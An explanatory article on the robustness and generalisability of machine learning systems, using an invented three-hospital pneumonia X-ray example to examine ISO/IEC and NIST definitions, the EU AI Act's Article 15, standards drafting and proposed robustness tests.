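# Robustness and generalisability of machine learning systems under varied circumstances

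## How models are trained, tested and deployed

Robustness is the ability of a machine learning system to keep performing well when its circumstances change, for example when its owners move it to another hospital or replace the camera that supplies its pictures. The standards bodies ISO and IEC describe it as maintaining a level of performance "under a variety of circumstances". Generalisability is closely related, and many people use the two words for the same thing.

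Models often reach high accuracy under training conditions and then fail in the settings where people rely on them, as Grote, Genin and Sullivan observe in *Reliability in Machine Learning*. Some of these failures result from carelessness, but others occur even when developers follow the standard procedure exactly, and understanding those requires knowing the procedure.

### Models, labels and accuracy

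Software that reads chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia is built around a model. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators coordinate their rules, defines a model in its draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) as a "mathematical construct" that a training algorithm produces from data and that turns new input data into a prediction. The algorithm typically starts from a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and changes them step by step until the formula's outputs fit the examples in the data, so no programmer writes down what pneumonia looks like. In their standard vocabulary for AI, ISO/IEC (2022) also count outputs that do not concern the future as predictions, such as a translation or the diagnosis of a power failure that has already happened.

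Each example pairs an input (the X-ray) with a label (here "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia"). Practitioners often call the labels "ground truth", but labels can be wrong, because doctors sometimes misdiagnose patients. ISO/IEC note that the term does not imply a match with the real world.

Accuracy is the share of examples for which the model's output matches the label, and error is the share for which it doesn't. Accuracy is the simplest score, but developers also use others because accuracy counts all mistakes equally, and missing a case of pneumonia is usually worse than raising a false alarm.

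### Training, validation and test data

High accuracy on the training examples is weak evidence that a model will work on new ones. A program could store every training X-ray with its label and look up the answers. It would score 100% on the stored images but could only guess about a new one. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, opens with a memorising program like this. Developers hold back some of their data so they can test a model on examples it hasn't seen.

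*Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) explains that developers usually split their examples at random into three separate parts. They fit the model's parameters on the training data. They use the validation data to choose among candidate models that differ in settings training does not adjust, such as how large a correction the algorithm makes at each step. They hold back the test data until the end, then use them to estimate how often the finished model will be wrong. The EU's AI Act has the same three categories, and defines testing data as data for an "independent evaluation" that confirms a system's expected performance before it goes on the market (European Commission, *Article 3*).

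A test set provides an independent check only once, as Grote and colleagues point out. A developer who reads the test score, changes the model and tests again has used the test data to build the model, and the second score will tend to be too good. Trying many models also makes a misleading score more likely. If each score has a 5% chance of being misleading, twenty models will produce about one misleading score on average, and the model with the luckiest score will look best.

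Freiesleben and Grote report that, in practice, developers usually deploy whichever model has the lowest test error, which makes the test set part of model selection. Moritz Hardt writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that researchers put their test sets on the internet, although statistical principles required keeping them locked away.

Test data can also lack independence from the training data even when nobody has reused them. Suppose one patient has two X-rays and the random split puts one in the training data and the other in the test data. The test then partly measures how well the model has memorised that patient. IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025) therefore asks manufacturers to consider every potential source of dependence between the two sets, including patients, sites and how the data were acquired.

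### Distributions and the i.i.d. assumption

A test covers perhaps a few thousand patients, but the developer wants to know how the model will perform on future patients. Applying the test results to them requires an assumption about where both groups come from.

A distribution is the pattern of how often each kind of input and correct answer occurs in some setting. At one hospital, it includes how many patients have pneumonia, how many of those show a cloudy patch on the lung, which scanner took the picture, and how often each combination of these facts occurs. The standard assumption is that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each comes separately from the same distribution. The 2021 edition of *Dive into Deep Learning* calls this a strong assumption, and adds that "we would be dead in the water" without any assumption of this kind.

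The assumption that data are independent and identically distributed can fail on either count in ordinary work. *Experimental Design for Bathymetry Editing* (2020) describes a project on sea-depth data whose team first split the data randomly into training and test sets, then found that this failed in several ways. One problem, which the team called sequentiality, violated independence, and another, diversity, violated identical distribution. The hospital equivalents would be a run of X-rays from the same patient and a data set that pools clinics with very different patients.

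Where the assumption does hold, testing becomes ordinary statistics. Write *f* for the model and *P* for the distribution. The expected error, R(*f*), is the probability that *f* gives the wrong answer on a fresh example from *P*. Nobody can observe it directly. What the developer can observe is the share of wrong answers among *n* test examples. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions that together justify treating the observed share as an estimate of R(*f*):

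1. The test data are independent of the model.
2. They are an i.i.d. sample from *P*.
3. There are enough of them.

According to *Generalization in Classification*, about 10,000 test examples are enough to measure a classifier's error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, even in the worst case. The standard deviation of the measured error on *n* examples is at most √(0.25/*n*), so halving the margin takes four times as many examples.

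Checking the second condition, the i.i.d. assumption, is much harder than counting test examples. Freiesleben and Zezulka hold that the assumption is "not directly testable" and treat it as a guide to collecting data. Freiesleben and Grote hold that statistical tests could show that training and deployment data satisfy it, given vast data sets and a lot of computing power, but that in practice developers mostly justify it by what they know about the field. Part of the difficulty is that the distribution *P* usually has no precise definition. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), a study of a well-known collection of small labelled pictures, notes that for this reason one can rarely argue that a new test set comes from exactly the same distribution as the old one.

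### The generalisation gap

Generalisation means doing well on examples outside the training data. Unless someone states otherwise, those examples come from the same distribution. The usual measure of how far a model falls short of it is the generalisation gap:

generalisation gap = error on the underlying distribution − error on the training data

A model that gets 1% of its training X-rays wrong, and would get 5% of new ones from the same hospital wrong, has a generalization gap of four percentage points. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that this gap is also called "generalization error" or "excess risk". Other writers use "generalization error" only for the error rate on new data, which is 5% in this example.

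A model can have a small gap between its training error and test error and still perform badly. *Learning Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds from Optimization* (2022) gives the example of an untrained neural network, which does about equally badly on training and test data, so the gap is small even though the error can be very large.

The second term of the formula is easy to compute, since the developer only has to count mistakes on the training data. The developer uses test error to estimate the first term. Training error cannot serve this purpose because training chose the parameters to make it low. The model is already fixed when the test examples are drawn at random from *P*, so its average error over many of them is close to its average error under *P*.

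By the same reasoning, the estimate does not extend to a model deployed where the data follow a different distribution, *Q*. The model's error there is an average over a different mix of cases, and the test drew no sample from that mix. Estimating error on *Q* from a test on *P* requires strong assumptions about how the two are related, as *Dive into Deep Learning* notes. Statistical learning theory, the mathematics behind guarantees about test and training error, provides no guarantees for a model used on a distribution other than the one that produced its training data, according to Grote and colleagues.

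Data from *Q* can appear at deployment, when the developer releases the model and it starts processing live data, often with nobody supervising or cleaning the inputs first. Freiesleben and Grote stress that the deployment distribution can change over time, partly because of the model's own predictions. Regulators expect such changes to some degree. IMDRF's draft warns that performance may degrade when real-world data differ significantly from the training data, and its 2025 principles call for monitoring after release.

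### Three hospitals

An invented example shows how much can go wrong even when the test goes well. At each of three hospitals, A, B and C, half the patients who get a chest X-ray have pneumonia. Two features of the image may help identify these patients.

One sign is a lung opacity, a cloudy patch where the lung should look dark. Its presence or absence agrees with the diagnosis in 80% of cases at every hospital. The other sign is a marker that one particular scanner prints at the edge of the image. The marker is unrelated to the lungs, but at hospital A that scanner is in the ward that takes most of the pneumonia patients, so the marker agrees with the diagnosis in 95% of cases. At hospital B, patients with and without pneumonia are scanned on it equally often, and the agreement is 50%. At hospital C, the scanner is in a clinic that mostly sees people without pneumonia, and the agreement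 is 20%. These rates are the same for sick and healthy patients. Among patients with the same diagnosis, whether the opacity is misleading is independent of whether the marker is misleading.

The marker example is plausible, since Grote and colleagues mention models that classify disease by annotations in the margins of medical images.

Now compare three rules that a model might end up computing. Rule O follows the opacity. Rule M follows the marker. Rule N ignores the image and always answers "no pneumonia". Their accuracies are:

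| Rule | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| O (opacity) | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| M (marker) | 95% | 50% | 20% |
| N (always "no pneumonia") | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The developer has data only from hospital A. Suppose the test set holds 1,000 of its patients. On average, both signs are right for 760 of them, only the marker for 190, only the opacity for 40, and neither for 10. Rule M therefore gets about 950 patients right, rule O about 800 and rule N about 500. These figures vary by chance, but in 95% of such tests M's score is within about 1.4 percentage points of its true value and O's within about 2.5, far too little variation to close the 15-point gap between them. Rule M scores highest, so the developer selects it. A validation set from hospital A would have led to the same choice earlier.

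A model that combined both signs would not have avoided this. Rules O and M give the same answer when the signs agree. The signs disagree for about 230 of the 1,000 patients, and the marker is right for 190 of them. The best way to use the two signs at hospital A is therefore to follow the marker every time, so a perfect training algorithm would arrive at rule M.

The generalisation gap does not reveal the problem either. Rule M is wrong for about 5% of the training patients and 5% of new patients at hospital A, so its gap is close to zero. Rule N's gap is also close to zero, although it is wrong half the time. A larger test would not help. Testing a million patients from hospital A would measure the 95% accuracy to within a fraction of a percentage point, but would still include nobody from B or C.

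All three of Freiesleben and Zezulka's conditions can hold here. The test patients played no part in building the rule, they are an i.i.d. sample of the patients at hospital A, and there are plenty of them. The conclusion that rule M is about 95% accurate at A is correct. Freiesleben and Zezulka call that step a generalisation inference. They distinguish it from an extrapolation inference, which applies a score to other data sets and needs separate evidence that performance stays similar there. Rule O's performance does stay similar, but rule M is no better than a coin toss at hospital B and is wrong for four patients in five at hospital C, which is worse than ignoring the X-ray. The 95% score at A would therefore not have justified selling the software to all three hospitals.

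## The ISO/IEC definition of robustness and its use in guidance and law

Rule O is equally accurate at all three hospitals, so most people would call it robust and rule M fragile. They would probably cite the one-sentence definition that ISO and IEC published in 2022, which the US standards body NIST copied into its guidance on AI risk. European law also requires some AI systems to be robust, but it leaves the details to standards that are still unfinished.

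### A glossary for all information technology

The definition appears in ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary*, usually cited as TS 5723. TS stands for technical specification, a type of document that ranks below a full international standard. This one is a nine-page glossary with no tests or requirements. ISO/IEC published it on 22 July 2022 for every field that uses information technology, including AI.

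Its main entry defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations "in a verifiable way", and a note explains that this includes measuring things and demonstrating them with objective evidence. Another note lists fifteen characteristics that can make up trustworthiness, including robustness, accuracy, reliability, resilience and safety.

The committee took the definitions of these characteristics from existing ISO and IEC vocabularies, choosing whichever seemed to fit best. The definition of accuracy comes from a standard on describing locations in digital maps, one definition of resilience from a standard on sustainable buildings, and one definition of reliability from an electrotechnical dictionary. Nobody designed them as a set, which may be why some overlap.

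In entry 3.2.16, ISO/IEC define robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". According to the entry's source note, the committee took this definition from ISO/IEC 22989, the general AI vocabulary, and changed only "any" to "a variety of". The note gives no reason for the change. ISO and IEC published both documents in July 2022, and the definition written specifically for AI is much stronger because it requires a system to maintain its performance under any circumstances.

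The entry refers readers to a definition of "system". It has no such reference for "performance" or "circumstances".

### "Any circumstances" and "a variety of circumstances"

Other standards word the definition differently. SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)*, part of an online handbook of systems engineering, gives a 2010 wording. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), technical report TR 24029-1, defines robustness for AI systems. So does ISO/IEC 25059, a standard on the quality of AI systems, which the software-quality website arc42 quotes.

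| Document | What the system has to keep up | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC/IEEE (2010) | Correct functioning | Invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions |
| TR 24029-1 (2021) | Level of performance | Any |
| ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) | Level of performance | Any |
| TS 5723 (2022) | Level of performance | A variety |
| ISO/IEC 25059 (2023) | Level of functional correctness | Any |

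If the definition of robustness says "any" circumstances, one counterexample refutes a claim that a system is robust. Even rule O's score would fall at a fourth hospital where many healthy patients have cloudy patches left by old infections. In a note to TR 24029-1, ISO/IEC explain that the report deals mainly with changes in the input data, but that the definition is broader so as not to exclude hardware failure. Read literally, the definition would require X-ray software to keep diagnosing at its usual rate while the computer it runs on breaks down. The report's test procedure is much narrower. Testers first choose particular goals and metrics, and every evaluation of robustness is treated as specific to its case.

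"A variety of", by contrast, can be too easy to satisfy. Suppose five more hospitals keep the marker-printing scanner in the pneumonia ward, as hospital A does, and the marker agrees with the diagnosis equally often there. Rule M would be about 95% accurate at all six, and its developer could truthfully claim that it maintains its performance at a variety of hospitals, even though it fails at B and C. The committee's edit replaced a claim that hardly any system could meet with one that many can, but a buyer who hears the weaker claim still doesn't know which hospitals it covers.

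The 2010 wording roughly specifies the circumstances it covers. It suits conventional software, where a typical concern is a user typing letters into a date field. But it doesn't obviously cover hospital C, where every X-ray is a valid image of a real patient and the scanner works perfectly. Hospital C differs from hospital A only in how often the marker and the disease occur together.

"Performance" is ambiguous too. According to a final draft of ISO/IEC 25059, quoted by arc42, software engineers typically use the word for how fast and efficiently a program runs, while people in AI use it for how well a system does its task. Suppose the software takes ten seconds per image at hospital A but ten minutes on hospital B's old computers, and its answers are just as good. The system is robust if performance means functional correctness, but not if it means speed. ISO/IEC 25059 avoids the ambiguity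 by using "functional correctness" instead. TS 5723, which covers all of information technology, keeps "performance", so it can be read either way. The AI committee has since chosen the AI meaning in a draft on statistical methods, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), which also returns to "any circumstances".

A smaller difference is that the 2010 wording and 25059 describe robustness as a "degree", while the other three documents call it an "ability". A degree can be higher or lower, so one system can be more robust than another, whereas an ability sounds like something a system either has or lacks.

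### Accuracy, reliability and resilience

Since 2021 all these definitions have compared a system's performance with its own performance under other circumstances. Rule N, which always answers "no pneumonia", misses every patient who has the disease, but it maintains its level of performance perfectly, so it is as robust as rule O under the wording of TS 5723.

ISO/IEC define accuracy as the closeness of results to the true values, or to values that people accept as true. Robustness measures only whether a system maintains its accuracy, so a claim of robustness means little unless the level of accuracy is also stated.

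TS 5723 defines reliability twice. The cybersecurity definition refers to consistent intended behaviour and results. The definition for systems in general is the ability to "perform as required, without failure" for a given length of time and "under given conditions", which include the environment, the stress on the system and its maintenance. In this general definition, the conditions stay fixed over time, and the system is judged against an external requirement instead of its own earlier score.

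Suppose hospital A's contract demands 90% accuracy for five years. Rule M can meet it if the scanner stays in the same ward, so M can be reliable at A without being robust to a move to B. Rule N is robust, but its accuracy is below 90%, so it would breach the contract from the first day. The contract would also have to define failure carefully. Rule M misdiagnoses one patient in twenty, so if every wrong diagnosis counted as a failure, the software would rarely run for a day "without failure".

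Standards differ on how robustness and reliability relate. TS 5723 lists them side by side. ISO/IEC 25059 makes robustness a sub-characteristic of reliability, as ISO/IEC (2023) note in a standard on testing neural networks by mathematical proof.

A system can be resilient even if its performance falls, as long as it recovers or fails gently. TS 5723 also has two entries for resilience. The governance entry covers anticipating, adapting to, resisting or quickly recovering from a disruptive event. The systems entry covers keeping functions and structure intact through internal and external change, and degrading gracefully when necessary. If the scanner at hospital A starts to produce blurred images, and the software flags them, passes them to a radiologist and resumes work after the repair, the software has been resilient but not robust, because it diagnosed nobody in the meantime. The distinction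 is less clear for a system that keeps working throughout, since keeping functions intact through change is close to what robustness means.

### NIST's additions

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 as voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. One chapter, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), takes several definitions from TS 5723 and comments on each. Its commentary on robustness goes well beyond the definition.

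NIST's most visible addition to the ISO/IEC definition is the term "generalizability". NIST uses the ISO/IEC sentence to define "robustness or generalizability" and cites TS 5723 as the source, but the ISO/IEC entry contains only the word "robustness". NIST's decision to equate the two terms is open to dispute.

NIST also widens the range of circumstances to include uses that nobody initially anticipated. Moving the X-ray software to another hospital changes only the setting, but a doctor who starts using it to look for lung tumours changes the task. It is then unclear what maintaining the level of performance would mean, because the developer measured that level by counting correct answers about pneumonia. Developers also cannot test in advance for a use they haven't thought of. NIST calls robustness a "goal" here, which is probably the right word, because no test before release can fully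 confirm it.

NIST says that a robust system should not only perform "exactly as it does under expected uses" but also minimise potential harm to people in unexpected settings. Both requirements are stricter than the ISO/IEC text. "Exactly" rules out even a small drop in performance, and the harm requirement sets a standard that doesn't depend on the system's own past behaviour. Rule N would meet the first requirement but fail the second, because it sends home everyone with pneumonia.

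The two halves can also conflict. At hospital C, the safest option for software built on rule M would be to detect that it cannot handle the images reliably and refer them all to a radiologist. That would limit the harm, but the software would no longer be performing as it did at hospital A. NIST's wording therefore includes some of what ISO/IEC call resilience, even though the framework treats resilience separately, as the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event.

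NIST also warn that accuracy and robustness "can be in tension with one another". They give no example in that passage, but the three hospitals are one. A developer who picks rule O over rule M loses 15 percentage points of accuracy at hospital A, but gains 30 at B and 60 at C. If each hospital has the same number of patients, O is right 80% of the time overall and M only 55%. Rule M is still the better choice for a developer who will sell only to hospital A.

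NIST leaves the choice of metrics and precise threshold values to human judgement, and recommends continued testing or monitoring after deployment. According to a notice on NIST's website in July 2026, a revised version of the framework was in progress, so the 2023 text was still current at that point.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be robust. Most of the Act's obligations concern these systems, which could seriously affect safety or fundamental rights in fields such as healthcare, education, employment and law enforcement. Before selling one, the provider must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets a list of requirements, including those in Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

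*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) summarises what the EU AI Act requires here. A high-risk system must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life, and must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. If it keeps learning after release, the provider must also reduce the risk that feedback loops bias the system's outputs. For example, if doctors accepted the X-ray software's diagnoses without checking them and the hospital used those diagnoses as labels for further training, the software would learn to repeat its own mistakes.

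Tamponi and colleagues call Article 15 vague because it sets no metrics or thresholds. It also uses "resilient" to explain robustness, although ISO/IEC define the two words separately. Article 15 is more demanding than TS 5723 in one respect, because it requires an "appropriate" level, meaning one that suits the purpose. A provider therefore could not defend rule N on the grounds that its score never changes.

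The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. StandICT.eu's call for experts, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, explains that companies with high-risk systems can obtain a "presumption of conformity" by following these standards. Authorities then assume that the system meets the matching legal requirement unless there is evidence that it doesn't. For most providers, the definition in the standard will therefore matter more in practice than the wording of the Act.

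The choice between "any" and "a variety of" therefore matters. Tamponi and colleagues think regulators may adopt the version with "any circumstances", which already appears in CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), a European edition of TR 24029-1 that the European standards body CEN approved in December 2023. They overstate its role by calling it a harmonised standard. ISO/IEC describe its purpose as giving background on existing methods for neural networks, and it does not set a level of robustness that a provider could comply with. Tamponi and colleagues are right that copyright keeps the full text of most standards behind a paywall, so researchers often work with their own definitions.

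### The timetable and the unfinished standard

The high-risk duties, including Article 15, were originally due to apply from August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The December 2027 date applies to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as hiring and education, and the August 2028 date to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts and toys. X-ray software is a medical device, so the August 2028 date would probably apply to it.

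The standards were late well before the postponement. Commission officials attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise at a meeting described in *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025), from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which follows the drafting.

Robustness is also now planned as a separate standard, rather than sharing one with accuracy. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project record kept by the German standards body, shows that work on a joint standard for accuracy and robustness began in May 2025, as Part 2 of a larger framework. By July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an overview from Luxembourg, listed Part 2 as "Transparency" and showed no part on accuracy or robustness. DIN lists two new projects that began on 4 August 2026, Part 4 on accuracy and Part 5 on robustness, the latter with the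 planned number EN 18229-5.

The new division follows the Commission's request, which lists accuracy and robustness as separate items. This makes some sense because a system can have either property without the other. It has also left some official advice out of date. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, offers providers a non-binding *Robustness guideline* to use until the harmonised standards arrive. The guideline refers them to Part 2 for accuracy and robustness, but Part 2 is now a draft on transparency.

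Work on Part 5 started sixteen months before the first of the new deadlines. The drafters may be able to reuse text from the joint project, but progress on other standards in the programme suggests that sixteen months is tight. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026) reports that the text of the risk management standard was finished in December 2025 and sent to the Commission. Seven months later, the Luxembourg overview still listed that standard as under development. The cybersecurity standard, which covers the remaining subject of Article 15, went out for public comment in May 2026, according to the record for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* draft. The robustness standard was not yet a separate project then.

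## What a claim of robustness must specify

The ISO/IEC definition of robustness does not specify what a system must maintain, under which changes, or how closely. The drafters of the new European standard will have to settle all three. Until a developer specifies them, no test could show that a claim of robustness is false.

### Target, modifier, domain and tolerance

People usually apply the word "robust" to a single thing, such as a coffee machine that rarely breaks down. Freiesleben and Grote object that this leaves the range of situations unspecified, which makes the concept hard to put to work. Their 2023 definition has four parts:

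- The target is whatever has to stay stable, usually the system's performance.
- The modifier is whatever changes, such as the hospital where the software runs.
- The domain is the set of changes to the modifier that the claim covers, in other words its range of circumstances.
- The tolerance is how far the target may move.

The target is robust to the modifier if no relevant change within the domain moves the target by more than the tolerance. In symbols, target T is robust to modifier M over domain D with tolerance α if

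d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D

Here m is a particular setting of the modifier, and d measures the distance between the target's ordinary value and its value after the change. The expression do(M = m), which comes from research on causation, means that someone sets the modifier to m rather than just finding it there. Suppose hospital B runs the software only at night, when less experienced staff take the X-rays. Comparing B's score with A's would then mix the effect of the hospital with the effect of the hour. The definition concerns what would happen if the software moved to hospital B and nothing else about its use changed. The claim can be true even if nobody carries out the move, although a buyer will want some evidence.

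For the three X-ray rules, the target is accuracy, measured first at hospital A. The modifier is the hospital, the domain is hospitals A, B and C, and the tolerance is 5 percentage points. Rule O (follow the opacity) is robust because its accuracy stays at 80% at every hospital. Rule N (always answer "no pneumonia") is also robust because its accuracy stays at 50%. Rule M (follow the scanner's marker) is not robust because its accuracy changes by 45 points at B and 75 at C. The condition must hold for every hospital in the domain, so rule M would fail because of C alone, however many other hospitals it did well at.

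M would meet the definition if the domain were the six hospitals that keep the scanner in the pneumonia ward, and would meet it even at B and C if the tolerance were 75 points. The definition allows a convenient domain or a generous tolerance, but it requires anyone claiming robustness to state both in writing, so that a buyer can object to them.

For Freiesleben and Grote, the size of the tolerance depends on the application. Software that supports clinical decisions should have a much smaller tolerance than a filter for emails from fraudulent academic publishers. They also point out that robustness is trivial when the modifier has no effect on the target. Repainting the hospital's walls, for example, would not affect Rule O's accuracy, but knowing this would not help a buyer. A useful domain therefore contains changes that could plausibly harm the target.

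### "Of what" and "to what"

"Performance" is still too vague, because it can mean several different scores. Tamponi and colleagues call this the question of "robustness of what", and argue that the answer should depend on which mistakes matter most. Two common scores are precision, the share of flagged cases that are correct, and recall, the share of true cases that the system finds. In their examples, a video filter for children should have high precision when it picks out safe videos, even if it leaves out some harmless ones, while a shop may accept false alerts from a shoplifting detector to catch most thieves.

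A system can be robust on one of these scores and fragile on another. Suppose the developer adds a clinic where only 10% of patients have pneumonia, and Rule O is still right for 80% of the sick and 80% of the healthy. Its accuracy and recall stay at 80%. But out of every 100 patients, it now flags 8 of the 10 who are ill and 18 of the 90 who aren't, so its precision is 31%, compared with 80% at hospital A. A doctor who trusts the software's alarms as much as before would be wrong about most of them.

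A claim of robustness must also specify what the model is robust to. Tamponi and colleagues consider a phrase like "robust to dissimilar inputs" too vague, since a model may cope with varied data from its own field but fail completely on unrelated data. They say that which changes are relevant depends on the use case, the data and the type of model.

Two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images compared the same score before and after a change in the images, but their tests had almost nothing else in common. In one study, researchers took a network that detects kidney cancer in tissue slides and tested it with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake. In the other, researchers trained a network to detect signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on American X-rays.

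The comparison shows how widely the meaning of "robust" can vary. The kidney network was also trained on one collection of slides and applied to another, from Aachen, so a change of data source was a concern for it too. The researchers chose different questions, and a hospital buying either system might want answers to both.

Tamponi and colleagues conclude that general standards are not enough on their own. The European Commission's research centre wants a small number of requirements that apply to all AI systems and are still clear enough to guide specific uses, but Tamponi and colleagues think this is hardly feasible. They instead propose combining general standards that set the principles and terms, standards for each sector that list the changes that matter there, and a public repository of tests that companies could add to as methods improve.

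This seems right about the choice of scores and changes. A standard for medical imaging could require tests on every scanner model a hospital is likely to own, which would make no sense for hiring software. Such a standard would help less with unexpected changes, because a list of changes for all of radiology would include markers in the margin only if somebody had thought of them. For now, the European work looks general, since DIN assigns the planned robustness standard to a working group on "foundational and societal aspects".

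### The draft international test

ISO/IEC 24029-3, a draft standard on statistical tests for neural networks, is the most detailed attempt so far to turn the ISO/IEC definition into a procedure. ISO (2025) circulated the draft for comment in December 2025. The enquiry stage ended on 28 April 2026, according to ISO's project data, but ISO's catalogue still listed the document as under development in June, so details may change.

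The draft starts from the system's intended domain, which is the inputs and conditions that its designers want it to handle. (Freiesleben and Grote use "domain" differently, to mean a set of changes.) In-domain robustness concerns unusual conditions within the intended domain, while out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness concerns conditions that typically occur outside it.

The draft's main example is a speech recognition system for German as people speak it in Germany. In-domain robustness covers distant voices in the background, a cheap microphone, a corrupted audio file, and rare words such as technical terms borrowed from English. OOD robustness covers Austrian German, which has its own words and pronunciation. Testing the system on Austrian speakers tells users what to expect if they use it for Austrian German, but doesn't imply that anyone designed it for that purpose. The tester can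 choose Austrian German alone, add Swiss German, or include every form of German other than the intended one.

Data is also out-of-distribution (OOD) when it contains familiar inputs in unfamiliar proportions. Hospital C's X-rays are therefore OOD for software designed for hospital A, even though each one could have come from A.

The boundary of the intended domain depends on how the developer describes it. If the domain is "German", poor results on Austrian speech are a failure of the product, but if it is "German as spoken in Germany", the same results are just information for users. A developer can therefore turn an in-domain failure into an OOD finding by describing the product more narrowly, so buyers should probably read the description before the scores.

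For OOD robustness, the draft mainly recommends measuring the performance drop. The tester scores the system under expected conditions, scores it in the same way under unexpected ones, and calculates the difference. ISO requires the tester to set a threshold before the assessment, and the system counts as robust if the drop is below it. The threshold is set first because a tester who has already seen a drop of 5.8 points can easily come to believe that 6 points is acceptable.

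In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, the draft requires testers to state a target (the score), a modifier and its domain (the conditions), and a tolerance (the threshold). It gives no numbers for the threshold, which should follow from the task, the use case and good practice in the field. This largely confirms the fear of Tamponi and colleagues, who wrote a month earlier that the draft was unlikely to supply enough detail for every context.

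The threshold applies to the measured drop, which varies by chance. Suppose a model's true accuracy falls from 80% to 74%, and a tester measures it on 1,000 patients from each setting. The model should fail a 5-point threshold, but it would pass about 30% of the time. A stricter tester could require the whole margin of error to lie below the threshold. Passing would then require more patients or a better model.

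The draft also describes a more direct method, which is to change each input in a known way and count how often the system responds wrongly. For example, the tester swaps neighbouring letters in a text to imitate typing errors and checks whether the output changes. This can give a very different result from the performance drop. If a model were 80% accurate before and after a scanner upgrade but made its mistakes on entirely different patients, its accuracy would not have dropped, but its answer would have changed for 40% of patients.

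### Stable but useless systems

Rule N is useless but passes every test so far at hospitals A, B and C, and some researchers accept this result. In *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness*, Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021) postulate that robustness is independent of accuracy, and state that a model which always gives the same answer is maximally robust. They measure how often a model's individual answers stay the same when someone perturbs the input, whether or not the original answers were right.

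Keeping the two properties apart allows them to prove a simple link between them. Let α now stand for the model's accuracy on the original data. Let ε be the share of cases in which the perturbation changes the correct answer, and δ the share in which it changes the model's answer. Accuracy on the perturbed data is then at least

α − ε − δ

The model can get a case wrong after the perturbation that it originally got right only if the correct answer or the model's own answer has changed. With 80% accuracy, ε of 1% and δ of 3%, at least 76% of the answers will still be right. For rule N, δ is zero, but accuracy starts at 50%, so the guarantee is weak.

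In practice, ε is easy to forget. The Spanish agency AESIA (2025) suggests testing software that detects false reports by randomly changing 5% of the words and checking that the classification stays the same. If one of those changes turns "stole" into "bought", the correct classification may well change too. A system that keeps its original classification would then be wrong, but the test would count the result as a success.

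The postulate is consistent, but people who read that a product is robust will tend to assume it works. Freiesleben and Grote avoid this by calling a system robust only if it generalises well under training conditions. Another remedy is to report two scores.

*ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) does this for software that predicts where road users will move, which self-driving cars need to plan. The researchers took about 45,000 traffic scenes from a Waymo dataset and divided them between training and testing in three unusual ways, and also randomly for comparison. The first unusual test set had the scenes with the most irrelevant road users, whom the researchers then removed. The second had the scenes with the highest safety relevance, and the third had atypical road layouts.

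They measured quality against a deliberately naive model that sees only a vehicle's own past movement, with no map and no other traffic. They measured stability against the same model's results on the random split. Each score is a ratio, the reference's error divided by the model's error, so anything above 1 beats the reference. They combined the ratios for familiar and unfamiliar scenes by multiplying them and taking the square root, then averaged over five kinds of error. Averaging over the three shifts gives these scores for the naive model and the four serious ones, from Navarro and colleagues:

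| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The naive model is the most stable but by far the least accurate. On ordinary scenes, even the best of its six predictions missed a vehicle's final position by almost 11 metres on average, compared with just over 2 metres for Wayformer. Navarro and colleagues note that a weak predictor has little accuracy to lose.

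In the safety-relevant scenes, the share in which one of AutoBot's predicted paths ran into another road user's real path rose from 2.2% to 3.2%. This was the steepest relative rise of the five models, but AutoBot still had the lowest rate. A carmaker who cares about collisions should therefore prefer AutoBot in such scenes, despite its stability score.

The X-ray rules show that the quality score also has a weakness. With rule N as the naive reference and hospital A as both the familiar data and the unshifted setting, rule O has a quality of 2.5, because its error is 20% against N's 50% at every hospital. Rule M has an error of 5% at hospital A, which gives a ratio of 10 there, and its ratios are 1 at B and 0.625 at C. Its quality is therefore √(10 × 1) ≈ 3.2 for B and √(10 × 0.625) = 2.5 for C, or about 2.8 on average. M scores higher than O because half of the quality score depends on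 performance at hospital A, where M does well.

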